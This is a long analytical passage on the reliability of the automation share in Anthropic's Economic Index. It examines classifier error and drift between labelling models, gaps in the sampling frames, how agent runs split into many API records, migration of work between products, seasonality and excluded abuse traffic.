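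The split between that 40% and the remaining 60% is not a split between augmentation and automation. When a user and Copilot work on a report together, the goal and the action are both writing, so they match even though the work is collaborative. Tomlinson and colleagues also caution that their data do not show whether AI will replace workers in the occupations whose activities overlap most with AI's.

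Applied to the four hard cases, the definitions would probably give these results:

| Conversation | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user pastes error messages for an hour | Feedback loop, so automation | Mostly Doing | Goal and action match: both are fixing a program |
| The user rewrites a one-line request's answer by hand | Directive, so automation | Doing | Goal and action match: both are writing |
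| A long discussion ends in "just do it all" | Task iteration or learning, so augmentation | Mostly Asking, with Doing at the end | Goal is buying supplies; action is mostly advice |
| The user acts on an answer without reading it properly | Learning, so augmentation | Asking | Goal is managing a medicine; action is advice |

Microsoft's description of the AI system's action is the most useful of the three for assessing agentic risk, because it could in principle distinguish an agent that places an order from a chatbot that recommends a supplier. OpenAI's message labels would at least record the final instruction in the third case, which Anthropic's frequency rule obscures. None of the three schemes identifies the careless reader in the fourth case.

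Anthropic's 1-to-5 autonomy rating is an alternative measure, and it can disagree sharply with the automation label. In the June edition, translations were among the outputs with the lowest autonomy, because the source text largely determines the answer, while websites, games and presentations were among the highest. But Anthropic gives "translate this document" as an example of a directive request, and Handa and colleagues found that web design was one of the main uses under task iteration. A person who refines a website over twenty messages can therefore leave Claude far more decisions than a person who asks for a translation, even though only the translation counts toward the automation share.

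## Errors and drift in the classifier

Claude labels each conversation as automation or augmentation, and it would sometimes get this wrong even if everyone agreed on the definitions. Anthropic has also changed the Claude model that does the labelling several times since the Index began. If Claude's error rates stay constant, they distort the level of the automation share and shrink its movements. If they change, the share can rise or fall even when nobody has changed how they use Claude. In the August 2025 data, using a different labelling model moved the share by 4 points.

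### The check on 150 conversations

The published accuracy figure for the five labels dates from the first edition. Handa and colleagues took 150 conversations that Claude had labelled and judged whether each label was the best of the five. They agreed with Claude on 136 of them, or 90.7%. With so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 94%, so Claude might mislabel between one conversation in 18 and one in 7.

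The result is still good evidence that the labels are meaningful, since a classifier that gave every conversation the most common label would be right at most about a third of the time. Handa and colleagues also set a stricter standard here than when they checked how well Claude matched conversations to work tasks. For those matches, they asked only whether the match was acceptable, and it was in 95.3% of cases at the top of the task hierarchy, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the level of individual O*NET statements.

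The 150 conversations were not a random sample, because they came from chats on which users had sent Anthropic feedback, which the company's privacy policy lets its researchers read. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that such chats probably differ from ordinary ones, but consider them more reliable than open-source collections. People may be more likely to send feedback when an answer is unusually good or bad. Someone who asks for a translation, copies it and leaves has little reason to send any, so quick delegation may be rare in the sample. If quick delegation is also easy to recognise, Claude's accuracy on ordinary traffic would be higher than 90.7%, but this is a guess that only a check on that traffic could settle.

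Handa and colleagues did not publish a confusion matrix, a table showing how often a classifier mistakes each label for another. Without it, readers can't tell how many of the 14 mistakes affected the automation share. If Claude labeled a feedback loop as directive, the share stayed the same because both labels count as automation, but if it labeled one as task iteration, the share fell because task iteration counts as augmentation. A matrix for five labels contains 20 error rates, too many to estimate from 14 mistakes. If the 150 conversations had the same mix as the December 2024 sample, about 40 were directive and about 24 were feedback loops.

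The raters were also judging labels that Claude had already chosen. A person shown a plausible label may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one themselves, so the procedure probably overstates Claude's accuracy. In a stricter test, two people would label each conversation without seeing Claude's label or each other's. This would also measure how often people agree. If two careful readers disagree about whether a long discussion that ends in "just do it all" is directive, Claude's label can't usefully be called right or wrong.

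Conversations that mix automation and augmentation may be fairly common. In the January 2026 edition, Appel and colleagues reported that users pursued several tasks in 9% of Claude.ai conversations, by Claude's estimate, but each of those conversations gets only one collaboration label. For example, a user might have an email translated, which is automation, and then spend ten messages learning about French grammar, which is augmentation.

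The order of the options may also cause errors, which checking only one version of the prompt can't reveal. When Handa and colleagues used Claude to identify the occupational skills shown in a conversation, they shuffled the list each time to avoid bias from the order. The published prompt for the collaboration labels always lists "Directive" first. If Claude slightly favours the first option when the right label is unclear, the directive share is too high. Anthropic could easily test this by labelling the same sample with the list reversed.

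The check covered only chats, so it gives no accuracy figure for the API. It also gives none for individual languages or for conversations on which Claude answered "None". The missing language figures matter because Appel and colleagues reported in the September 2025 edition that people in countries with little Claude use delegate more, even after adjusting for differences in their tasks. If Claude labels collaborative exchanges less accurately in Indonesian than in English, part of that difference could come from the labelling.

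For Anthropic's January 2026 edition, Appel and colleagues compared nine new classifiers, for things such as task success and autonomy, with a human researcher's judgements. They used a small set of chats with user feedback, and a mix of internal and synthetic data for the API. They kept the classifiers that were "directionally accurate", meaning roughly that a higher score goes with more of the thing measured. The nine did not include the collaboration labels, and directional accuracy would be too weak a standard for them, because it can show that coding is harder than trip planning but not that a share has moved by 4 points.

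Appel and colleagues found that prompt design affected how well their classifiers worked. For task success, a simple classifier matched human ratings better than a complex one. Asking Claude to reason before answering substantially improved three of the nine classifiers, and they kept that step only for those three. The original prompt for the collaboration labels also asks for two or three sentences of reasoning. If Anthropic removed that step, the labels could shift even if the five definitions stayed the same.

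### How errors change the share

Two error rates determine the effect on the automation share. Sensitivity is the fraction of truly automated conversations that Claude labels as automated. Specificity is the fraction of all other conversations that Claude correctly leaves out of automation. "True" here means the label that careful human readers would agree on. The observed share combines the automated conversations that Claude catches with the others that it wrongly includes:

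observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Suppose that 430 of every 1,000 conversations are truly automated and that Claude correctly labels 396 of them, a sensitivity of 0.92. If it also mislabels 5% of the other 570 as automated, it adds about 28, and the observed share is 42%. If Anthropic then switches to a model with the same sensitivity that mislabels 12% of the 570, the 28 becomes 68 and the observed share rises to 46%, although people are using Claude exactly as before.

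Rearranging the formula gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.907, an observed rise of 6 points, from 43% to 49%, would correspond to a true rise of about 7 points, from roughly 41% to 49%. In general, when the error rates stay the same, the change in the observed share equals the change in the true share multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.814 here. Across the confidence interval for both rates, a 6-point observed rise would correspond to a true rise of between 7 and 9 points. Constant errors can make a real trend look smaller but can't create one, and they can reverse it only if the classifier does worse than chance.

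The value of 0.907 for both rates is only an illustration, because the check measured overall agreement on five labels, not either rate. Some of the disagreements may have been between two automation labels or two augmentation labels, and the rest may have gone mostly in one direction. If all 14 mistakes were augmentation that Claude labeled as automation, and the same rate held across the whole sample, the true automation share would be about 34%, not the published 43%. If all 14 were automation labeled as augmentation, it would be about 52%. The true share is probably much closer to 43%, but the published check doesn't rule out that automation was already the majority in December 2024.

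The correction also changes comparisons between groups. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic found that women's automation share was 7.3 points lower than men's. With both rates at 0.907, the true gap would be about 9 points. This assumes that Claude mislabels both groups' conversations at the same rates, which is doubtful because the women in the survey also used Claude Code less and chat more. A Claude Code session with a single prompt is presumably easy to label as directive, while a winding chat is easier to mislabel.

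Correcting for classifier errors could raise or lower the API's automation share. About 87% of the API records that received a label in August 2025 were labeled automated. With the same error rates as in the chat check, the true share would be about 95%. But because each API record is a single exchange, a request from the middle of a long collaboration can easily look like a one-off delegation. If Claude mislabeled half of the collaborative records as automated and correctly labeled 95% of the automated ones, the true share would be about 81%. Most records would still be automated, but the exact share would depend on an error rate that can't be estimated from the chat check.

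Error rates can also change when the mix of tasks changes, even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose Claude recognises 98% of automated formatting requests as automation but only 80% of automated debugging sessions, because a user who pastes in errors sometimes seems to be refining the result. If automated use is half formatting and half debugging, sensitivity is 0.89. If debugging falls to 30% of automated use, sensitivity rises to about 0.93, and with a true automation share of 45%, the observed share rises by more than a point and a half. Debugging became less common on Claude.ai between the first sample and August 2025, so a similar effect may have added to the measured rise in automation.

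### Two models on the same conversations

The best evidence on drift comes from a footnote to the September 2025 edition. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled that edition's August 2025 sample, while the older Sonnet 3.7 had labelled the March 2025 edition. To make the two editions comparable, Appel and colleagues also labelled the August sample with Sonnet 3.7. The automation share of that sample was 49% with Sonnet 4's labels and 45% with Sonnet 3.7's.

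Because the conversations were the same, the difference comes from the choice of labelling model, not from user behaviour or an unusual week. It is about 40 times the sampling error, which for a million conversations is about a tenth of a point either way. A margin of error based on sample size alone therefore understates the uncertainty in the automation share.

Between half and two-thirds of the apparent rise in the automation share came from the change of model. The March edition implied a share of about 43%, so the rise to August was 6 points with Sonnet 4's labels and 2 points with Sonnet 3.7's. The March figure probably leaves out unlabelled conversations, which the August figures include. If Sonnet 3.7 left as many August conversations unlabelled as Sonnet 4 did, about 4%, then excluding them raises the August shares to 51% with Sonnet 4 and 47% with Sonnet 3.7, and the rise becomes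 8 points or 4.

Directive use still rose significantly between March and August with Sonnet 3.7's labels, so the direction of the change is fairly secure. Its size is less certain, because with a million conversations in each sample, any difference above about 0.14 points is statistically significant by the usual test. The 12-point rise in directive use also compares one model's labels with another's. Appel and colleagues published no single-model figure for that rise, since they gave only the automation share for the Sonnet 3.7 rerun.

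The size of the gap also indicates what kind of errors the models make. If each model's sensitivity equaled its specificity, its errors would pull the observed share towards 50%. For Sonnet 4's share to be 49% when Sonnet 3.7's was 45%, Sonnet 4 would then have to be right no more than 60% of the time, which is hard to believe. At least one model must therefore be biased towards either automation or augmentation. At least one must also be 2 or more points away from the true share, whatever that is.

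At least 40,000 of the million conversations must have switched categories between the two models. The real number could be much higher, since conversations that moved into automation would cancel out those that moved out of it. Some may have moved between automation and "None", because two models could easily differ in how "liberally" they use that answer. Such moves are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Sonnet 3.7 would have had to answer "None" for about 12% of conversations, roughly three times as many as Sonnet 4.

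Handa and colleagues predicted that classification would improve as models did. A more accurate classifier would still change the series, so Anthropic would need to restate the older figures. Sonnet 3.7 may also have been closer to human judgement on these labels than the newer model. Human labels would settle the question, but Appel and colleagues reported none alongside the two results.

The choice of classifier could determine whether a safety researcher investigates a rise in the automation share. Under a rule to investigate any rise of 4 points or more between editions, Sonnet 4's labels would have triggered an investigation in September 2025, but Sonnet 3.7's labels for the same conversations would not have, based on the published figures.

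### The labelling model in each edition

| Edition | Automation share on Claude.ai | Labelling model |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 43%, later restated as 41% | Not named; Claude 3.5 Haiku did the screening |
| March 2025 | About 43% | Sonnet 3.7 |
| September 2025 | 49% | Sonnet 4 |
| September 2025, same sample relabelled | 45% | Sonnet 3.7 |
| January 2026 | 45% | Sonnet 4.5 |
| March 2026 | 44% (second-hand figure) | Not named in the main text; possibly Opus 4.5 or 4.6 |
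| June 2026 | No overall figure in the main text | Not named in the main text |

The first edition can't have used Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released after that edition appeared. Any comparison between December 2024 and a later date therefore involves at least one change of model, including the comparison that produced the 12-point rise in directive use.

The drop from 49% in August 2025 to 45% in November coincides with a change of classifier model. Sonnet 4.5 labelled the November sample, and Appel and colleagues mention the switch in a footnote, adding that such effects "tend to be modest", but they give no relabelled figure there. The 4-point drop is the same size as the gap between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 on the August data, so it is too early to call it a fall in delegation. The answer depends on the share that Sonnet 4.5 would have found in the August sample. If that share is 49%,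 delegation fell by 4 points. If it is 45%, as Sonnet 3.7 found, delegation did not change, and if it is 41%, delegation rose by 4 points while the published share fell.

The November shift appeared across many occupations, but this is weak evidence that behaviour changed. A new labelling model would apply the same biases to conversations about law, coding and cookery, so it would also move the share in many occupations at once. For the same reason, the breadth of the August rise doesn't show whether behaviour or the classifier changed.

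Anthropic tends to label each sample in the table with a recent model, and users at the time are also talking to recent models. A better model may change both how people behave and how Claude labels that behaviour. Because these changes happen together, readers can't separate them using the published series.

It is unclear which model labelled the February 2026 conversations used in the March 2026 edition. Anthropic's description of its public dataset lists that release as "Updated analysis with Opus 4.5/4.6". The same list names Sonnet 4 for the September 2025 release and Sonnet 4.5 for the January 2026 release, and those models did label those samples, which suggests that an Opus model labelled the February conversations. But Anthropic took that sample three months after releasing Opus 4.5 and just as it released Opus 4.6, so the note may only describe the models people were using.

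If the model did change, two results in that edition need rechecking. A new labelling model could easily cause a rise in augmentation as slight as the one Anthropic reported for Claude.ai. The sharp drop in automation on the API could be due to a model that answers "None" more readily, rather than to the growth of Claude Code.

The edition also changed its occupational codes. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its figure for computer and mathematical tasks uses the 2019 version, whereas earlier reports used the 2010 version. The change doesn't affect the platform-wide automation share, but it could affect comparisons of automation within an occupation over time, because a conversation that counted towards one occupation in November could count towards a different one in February.

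From December 2024 to February 2026, the automation share on Claude.ai rose by about 3 points, less than the 4-point gap between two models' results on identical data. The published figures therefore don't establish whether delegation on Claude.ai rose or stayed flat. A 4-point uncertainty is acceptable to economists who want to know whether roughly half of use is automated, but it is too large to determine the direction of a 3-point trend.

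### Ways to correct for drift

The simplest remedy is to freeze the classifier. If Anthropic labelled every edition with the same model and prompt, changes in the classifier could no longer shift the share. The rerun with Sonnet 3.7 was one step in this direction. However, Sonnet 3.7 dates from a time when most Claude use was chat, and an old model might misclassify the long agentic sessions that have become common since. Its accuracy would then decline without any visible sign in the series. Anthropic would also have to keep an outdated model running for years just for this.

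Anthropic could avoid that problem by labelling one sample with both the old and the new model whenever it switches models, and publishing both results. When statisticians change the basket of goods in a price index, they similarly calculate the old and new versions for the same month and join the two series there. Anthropic has published one such comparison, between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but not the most important missing one, between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5.

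Relabelling takes few resources, since a sample of 100,000 conversations would be enough to measure a 4-point gap precisely. Timing is the greater difficulty, because Anthropic must relabel the conversations while it still holds them. The continuous sampling introduced in the June 2026 edition makes this easier, because the old and new models could both label the same few weeks of traffic.

Linking can introduce errors because a gap between two models measured on August conversations may not hold in November. If the models disagree mainly about debugging and debugging becomes rarer, the gap shrinks. Each link adds a little uncertainty, so after five or six changes of model the joined series could have drifted some way from the truth. Relabelling can show that two models disagree, but not which is closer to human judgement.

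Anthropic could measure each new model's errors by having it label a fixed set of conversations that people have already labelled. It could then calculate the model's sensitivity and specificity and apply the correction formula. The set would have to be much larger than 150 conversations, because with that few, the corrected automation share for December 2024 would be uncertain by about 6 percentage points in each direction, even if the 150 were a random sample of ordinary use. A fixed set would also become outdated as usage changes, just as a frozen model would. A set collected in 2024 contains no long Cowork sessions, so a model could do well on it and still mislabel much of what people now do.

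Anthropic could avoid the ageing problem by having people label a fresh random sample from each edition. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining a small number of human labels with a very large number of model labels. For an automation share, its simplest form is

estimate = Claude's share over all conversations + (human share − Claude's share in the hand-labelled sample)

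Suppose Claude labels 49% of a million conversations as automated. People then label a random 3,600 of them and find 45% automated, where Claude found 48.5% in the same sample. Claude's labels are 3.5 points too high in the sample, and subtracting that from 49% gives an estimate of 45.5% for the whole million. The method doesn't require error rates to stay the same over time, because it measures the bias on the current traffic. It also works with any model, though a poor one makes the estimate less precise.

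The example's sample of 3,600 gives a margin of error of about 1 point if Claude and the human raters disagree on 9.3% of conversations. Without Claude's labels, people would have to read about 9,400 conversations for the same precision. With Claude's labels but only 150 hand-labelled conversations, the margin would be about 5 points, too wide to detect any change in the published series. To compare two editions, about 1,800 hand-labelled conversations from each would give a margin of 2 points on the change, enough to distinguish a real 4-point fall from no change. At two minutes per conversation, labelling each edition would take about 60 hours.

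Privacy is the main obstacle to using prediction-powered inference, which needs a random sample, because Anthropic's researchers read only conversations on which users have sent feedback. Applying a correction measured on those chats to everyone else's would repeat the selection problem of the original check. Anthropic could instead ask a random group of users for permission to read their conversations. It could also build on the survey in the June 2026 edition, which already links respondents' answers to their usage, by showing people a few of their own recent sessions and asking them to choose among the five labels. Respondents would know things about the sessions that no outside reader does, but they aren't a random sample of users either. Women made up only 12% of those whose answers were linked to usage, and Anthropic left out infrequent users.

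Anthropic could also publish Clio's count of the turns in each conversation. Counting turns needs no judgement from a model, so the method doesn't change when Anthropic adopts a new Claude model. If delegation really jumped between March and August 2025 and dropped back by November, the share of conversations with a single user message should have risen and fallen too. Turn count is a rough measure of delegation, because a single question about neural networks also takes one message, and a user may write five messages to hand over one complicated job. But if the turn counts stayed flat while the directive share moved by 7 points, the classifier would be the more likely cause.

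## Which traffic is sampled

Even a perfect classifier could label only the traffic Anthropic samples. The Economic Index has drawn its samples from several bodies of traffic, or sampling frames. None of them covers all use of Claude, let alone all use of AI, so the automation share leaves out agents that work outside the frame.

### What each frame covers

| Frame | What it covers | What it leaves out | One unit |
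|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, December 2024 to August 2025 | Free and Pro accounts | Business accounts, API traffic | A conversation |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | Free, Pro and Max accounts | Business accounts, API traffic | A conversation |
| First-party API | Software that calls Claude through Anthropic's own interface, including Claude Code in February 2026 | Claude bought through other cloud companies | One prompt and its response |
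| Chat and Cowork, June 2026 | Ordinary chats and Cowork sessions | Claude Code, API traffic | A conversation |
| Claude Code study, June 2026 | Sessions in which a person converses with Claude Code | Automated runs, third-party code editors | A session |

The Claude.ai samples come from accounts that individuals open for themselves. They originally covered Free and Pro accounts, and by November 2025 they also covered Max, a more expensive plan with higher usage limits. Neither version included Team and Enterprise, the plans that companies buy for their staff. Work still made up 46% of Claude.ai conversations in November, but a lawyer's conversations can be sampled only if she uses a personal account instead of her firm's.

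Adding Max accounts could have contributed to the drop in the automation share between August and November 2025, but it can't plausibly explain all of it. If Max accounts produced a tenth of the November conversations and the automation share for all other accounts was still 49%, the automation share for Max accounts would have had to be 9% to bring the total down to 45%.

The API sampling frame has bigger gaps. Appel and colleagues drew their August 2025 sample from customers who accounted for roughly half of first-party API usage, and reported 77% automation for that half. If the automation share in the other half were 60%, the share for all first-party traffic would be about 69%. Anthropic describes the source of the November sample only as its first-party API traffic, so the pool of customers may have widened between the two samples.

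First-party traffic also excludes customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex, which are cloud services that resell access to AI models, according to a footnote in the March 2026 edition. An insurer that uses Claude through Bedrock could hand its whole claims process to an agent without changing any figure in the Index.

The most detailed data on an agent product come from the study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Anthropic counted sessions in the command line, on Claude.ai and in the Claude Code desktop app. It left out third-party code editors, software built with its development kits, and "headless" runs, in which someone starts Claude Code with a single prompt and doesn't converse with it. Much of the excluded use is in automated pipelines, and Anthropic can't follow it from end to end as it can an ordinary session.

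Those are sensible reasons to leave such runs out of a study of how people work with an agent. In a study of risk, though, these runs are among the most important to count, because there may be nobody watching them. Anthropic calls the excluded use "a substantial share of activity" and says measuring it is a priority for future work. The API sample includes Claude Code traffic, so it may contain some of this use, but only as separate requests.

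By merging Cowork with ordinary chat, Anthropic added agentic office work to the main series but left out most agentic coding. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work nobody wants*, an article on an Anthropic analysis, half of Cowork's use is administrative or text work, such as reports, checklists and presentations. Software development is a small part because developers tend to use Claude Code.

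### How one agent run becomes many records

A single job may take many API requests. When a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a failing test, Claude Code sends the instruction to Claude, which responds with an action, such as opening a file. Claude Code carries out the action and sends the result back in a new request. This repeats until Claude has finished.

According to Anthropic, a typical Claude Code session contains about four user prompts, each of which sets off around 10 actions. If each action takes one request, the session produces about 40 API records, but it would count only once as a Claude Code session.

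Long runs therefore dominate a sample of API records. Suppose a company's software does 90 small jobs that take one request each and 10 agent runs that take 40 each. The agent runs are 10% of the jobs but 82% of the 490 records. The longest runs each account for the most records. About 2% of sessions in the Claude Code study averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, and about one in 2,300 averaged more than 500. Four prompts at 500 actions each would produce about 2,000 records, the same number as 50 typical sessions.

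Splitting a run also affects its labels. The record with the programmer's instruction looks directive. A later record may contain an error message from a test, which resembles a feedback loop because the input comes from the environment, although a program relayed it, not a person. Another may contain only the contents of a file, and Claude may label it "None".

The November 2025 figures fit this account. On the API, Anthropic found a directive share of 64% and an automation share of about 75%, which leaves about 11% for feedback loops. Each record holds a single exchange, so Claude must have inferred these back-and-forth loops from clues such as a pasted error. Agents that return the results of their own actions would produce many such clues, but so would people who debug with a chatbot built on the API.

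Suppose that Claude labels all 90 of the company's small jobs as automated, but only 60% of its agent records, and answers "None" for the rest. The automation share is then 67%. If the company doubles its agent runs from 10 to 20, the share falls to 64%, even though the company still delegates every job and now delegates 10 more. The sharp fall in API automation in February 2026, when Claude Code had become a large part of the traffic, could have happened this way.

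The same splitting affects Anthropic's task figures. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic explains that Claude Code splits its work into smaller API calls, which are labeled as distinct tasks. Coding's share of API traffic had grown, but the ten most common tasks kept roughly the same share because the new work was spread over many categories.

Anthropic could avoid the problem by grouping requests into jobs before sampling them. This is difficult for API traffic in general because, as Anthropic notes, requests arrive with no metadata that links them to earlier ones. It should be easier for Claude Code, where the company already counts sessions.

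### Why API traffic looks automated

The largest difference in the series is between products. In August 2025, the API records were 77% automation and 12% augmentation, while the Claude.ai records were split almost evenly. Appel and colleagues also found that automation was more common than augmentation in 97% of tasks on the API and 47% of tasks on Claude.ai.

The 97% mostly follows from the 77%, so it adds little as a separate finding. A task counts as automation-dominant whether automation leads by 50 points or by one. The average lead on the API was 65 points, so tasks could differ a good deal and automation would still lead in nearly all of them. On Claude.ai the average lead was about 2 points, so small differences between tasks were enough to put automation ahead in about half of them and behind in the rest.

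The task comparison does show that the contrast holds across almost everything businesses do with Claude on the API, not just a few heavily automated uses such as debugging. Appel and colleagues attribute it to the nature of programmatic access, in which a business supplies the context and Claude performs the task.

Some of the contrast comes from how Anthropic records API traffic. An editor might ask for a product description and then request four changes, each time giving an opinion of the latest draft. On Claude.ai this is one conversation, and Claude would label it task iteration, which counts as augmentation. If the editor works in a company's own writing tool that calls Claude through the API, the same exchange produces five records. The first contains a request and a draft, so it looks directive. A later request such as "Shorten this to 80 words" may look directive too if the classifier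 isn't given the earlier drafts. The automation share for the same work could therefore be 0% on Claude.ai and 100% through the API.

The labelling prompt is meant to capture how a person frames requests and engages with the assistant, but the text that reaches Claude through the API may be a template that a developer wrote months earlier. A template doesn't show whether the person using the product is curious or dislikes a draft. If an employee reads three versions of an email in a sales tool and picks the best, the records may show three complete delegations but not the employee's choice.

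For other API uses, the automation label is clearly correct. In November 2025, Anthropic identified requests to classify emails into predefined categories (0.23% of API records) and to generate cold sales emails for businesses (0.47%). Nobody sorts an inbox by discussing each email with Claude. It is hard to separate these cases from collaboration that is split across several records.

Anthropic could use data it already has to measure the effect of splitting conversations into single exchanges. It could split a sample of Claude.ai conversations this way, label each exchange as if it were an API record, and compare the results with labels for the whole conversations. If the automation share rose from 49% to 70%, splitting would explain most of the gap between Claude.ai and the API. If it rose only to 52%, the gap would mainly reflect how people and businesses use the two products.

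The API records seem to cover smaller pieces of work than the Claude.ai conversations. By Claude's estimate, the average API task would take a person 1.7 hours without AI, compared with 3.1 hours for the average Claude.ai conversation. Anthropic also found that Claude.ai users left more decisions to Claude on average, although the directive share was twice as high on the API.

The automation share is already so high that it has little room to rise, so it is a poor warning sign of agentic risk. With 77% of records automated and about 11% unlabelled, only 12% could still move from augmentation to automation. A business could go from having Claude sort a thousand emails to having it sort a million, or from having it sort emails to having it issue refunds, and the share would hardly change. The volume of API traffic and the kinds of action in it would be more informative.

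Readers also cannot combine the two automation shares into one figure for all Claude use, because each sample contains a million records regardless of how much traffic the product receives. With equal weights, 49% on Claude.ai and 77% on the API average 63%. If the API received four records for every conversation on Claude.ai, the average would be 71%. A shift in traffic from Claude.ai to the API would therefore raise the combined share even if the share within each product stayed constant.

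### When work moves between products

When people move delegated work from chats to agents, the automation share of chats can fall a lot. Suppose 450 of 1,000 chats are automated, and the people behind 200 of those 450 move the work to an agent product. The chat sample now has 250 automated conversations out of 800, so its automation share falls from 45% to 31%. People still delegate 450 jobs, but 200 of them now go to a system that can act on its own.

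| What the analyst counts | Automated | Total | Automation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats before the move | 450 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Chats after the move | 250 | 800 | 31% |
| Chats and agent sessions after the move | 450 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Chats and the agent's API requests after the move, at 40 per session | 8,250 | 8,800 | 94% |

The last row assumes that Claude labels all of the agent's requests as automated, which it probably wouldn't. Still, the share can range from 31% to 94% depending on the choice of frame and unit, with no change in what people delegate.

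Migration can also hide a real rise in automation. If 110 of the 550 collaborative chats became automated after the 200 had left, the automated share of chats would return to 45%, but people would be delegating 560 of the 1,000 jobs across both products, up from 450.

The chat share rises if people move collaborative work instead. If 200 of the 550 collaborative chats move to an agent that does the work from a single instruction, the chat share rises to 56%, because 450 of the remaining 800 chats are automated. In general, the chat share falls when the departing conversations are more automated than average and rises when they are less automated.

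It is unclear whether moving coding tasks to the API raised or lowered the automation share on Claude.ai. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic describes coding tasks as moving from "augmentative usage in Claude.ai to more automated workflows" on the API. If the chats that left were mostly augmentative, their departure would have raised the share, so something else must have offset the increase. But coding chats were split almost evenly between automation and augmentation in early 2025, and programmers may have moved the most easily delegated half first, which would have lowered the share.

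Anthropic's coding figures for Claude.ai and the API have moved in opposite directions since August 2025. The ten most common tasks on Claude.ai, many of them coding tasks, fell from 24% of conversations in November to 19% in February. Anthropic attributes part of this drop to coding work moving to the API and part to other changes in use, such as less coursework.

The migration of coders away from Claude.ai probably doesn't explain the fall in the automation share between August and November 2025. Computer and mathematical tasks fell from 36% of Claude.ai conversations to 34%. If departing coders caused that drop and nothing else changed, Claude.ai lost about 30 of every 1,000 conversations. Even if all 30 had been automated, the automation share would have fallen only from 49% to about 47%, less than half of the published 4-point fall. To explain the whole fall, coding would have had to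 drop to about 31% of conversations. The estimate is rough because newcomers who brought coding work to Claude.ai could have masked a larger departure.

An analyst can account for migration between products by following people instead. For the survey in the June 2026 edition, Anthropic took up to 20 recent sessions per respondent across Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code, so a task that a respondent moves from chat to Claude Code stays in their sample. Twenty sessions give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points for one person's share, but an average over the 9,700 respondents is much more precise. If Anthropic repeated the sampling with the same people every few months, it could tell whether a person was delegating less or had moved the work to another product, though it would still miss software that runs without them.

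The merged chat and Cowork frame partly solves the same problem, because it still includes a marketing manager who moves from chat to Cowork but not a programmer who moves to Claude Code. Any automation share Anthropic publishes for the merged frame won't be comparable with the older Claude.ai shares unless the company also publishes the share for chats alone over the same weeks.

### The timing of the samples

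In the daily data from the June 2026 edition, Anthropic found that personal use made up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations with Claude on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Weekend conversations involved less business correspondence and fewer slide decks, and more emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Claude Code users also did less work on backend architecture at weekends and more on AI agent design, quantitative trading and games.

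The weekly cycle barely distorts the older comparisons, because the samples from December 2024, August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026 each contain one weekend and are affected about equally. It matters more for the new daily series. If personal conversations had an automation share 10 points higher than other conversations, the overall share would rise by about 1.5 points every Saturday and fall back on Monday. Anyone watching the daily figures for a warning would need to average over whole weeks first.

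The samples also come from different times of year. The first came from the week before Christmas, the third from the August holidays, and the fourth from the middle of a school term. Anthropic found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. This was partly because students in some countries were on break. Coursework fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on break and by 5 points where the term was under way.

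The February week was unusual for another reason. It overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users, as Anthropic notes.

The November data are evidence against school holidays as the cause of the August 2025 spike in automation. Students who ask Claude to explain things would have been away in August, but if their return had caused the reversal, learning conversations should have accounted for most of the rise in augmentation. Anthropic found that the rise came mainly from task iteration. Students also iterate on essays, so the holidays may still have played some part.

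The safest way to remove seasonal effects is to compare the same time of year, but the Index has only one such pair so far. The automation share on Claude.ai was about 43% in February and March 2025 and 44% in February 2026, or about 45% without unlabelled conversations, which the earlier figure probably also leaves out. This rise of 1 or 2 points is smaller than the difference that changing the labelling model can make. Continuous sampling should eventually provide many more pairs, beginning with April 2026 and April 2027.

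### Excluded conversations and suspected abuse

The August 2025 sample from Claude.ai excludes conversations that Anthropic had flagged as potential trust and safety violations, according to Appel and colleagues. This is reasonable for an economic index, since a failed attempt to obtain malware is weak evidence about the labour market. But misuse is one source of agentic risk, and the filter removes the conversations in which Anthropic had already found signs of it.

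Excluding flagged conversations probably has little effect on the automation share itself, because they are presumably a tiny part of the total. It has a larger effect on what one can learn from the share. If criminals began to hand whole fraud campaigns to Claude and Anthropic's safety systems caught them, the safety team would know, but the published share would stay the same. If the systems missed them, the conversations would be counted as ordinary directive use, together with harmless requests such as translating a menu.

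Something like the second case may have happened in Utah. In August 2025, Utah's use of Claude per working-age person was 3.78 times what its population would predict, compared with 3.82 in the District of Columbia and 2.13 in California. Appel and colleagues found that a notable fraction of Utah's usage was possibly associated with coordinated abuse, and that the state's directive score was much higher than average. They kept the data and reported that robustness checks suggested the activity wasn't driving their results.

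A rough calculation supports them for the global share. The United States accounted for 21.6% of the world total, and Utah, with about 1% of the country's working-age population, produced roughly 4% of American use. Utah's conversations were therefore about 0.8% of the sample. Even if all of them had been directive, they would have raised the global directive share by only about half a point.

Abuse on the same scale would have been harder to notice in a larger state. If half of Utah's conversations were scripted, they doubled the state's total. The same conversations from California, which produced 25.3% of American use, would have added about 8% to its total. In California, requests for help with basic numerical tasks were 3.7 times as common as nationwide, and Appel and colleagues suggest that these may have been abuse or tests of the model's capabilities.

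The Utah case gives some support to using delegation data for safety. Utah's small population, very heavy use and exceptionally high directive score together deserved investigation, and the score was consistent with scripts sending one-off requests. An analyst could run the same check on other states, countries or groups of accounts. Comparing places in the same week, with the same classifier and sampling frame, avoids most of the problems that affect comparisons over time. The global directive share alone would have shown a difference of at most half a point.

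## Changes in who uses AI and for what

Even within a single product, the automation share can rise because the mix of users or tasks changes, which is called a composition effect. Analysts need to subtract this effect before treating a rising share as a sign that people trust AI more. They can do this with arithmetic if they know the size of each group of conversations and the share of it that is automated.

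### Separating mix from behaviour

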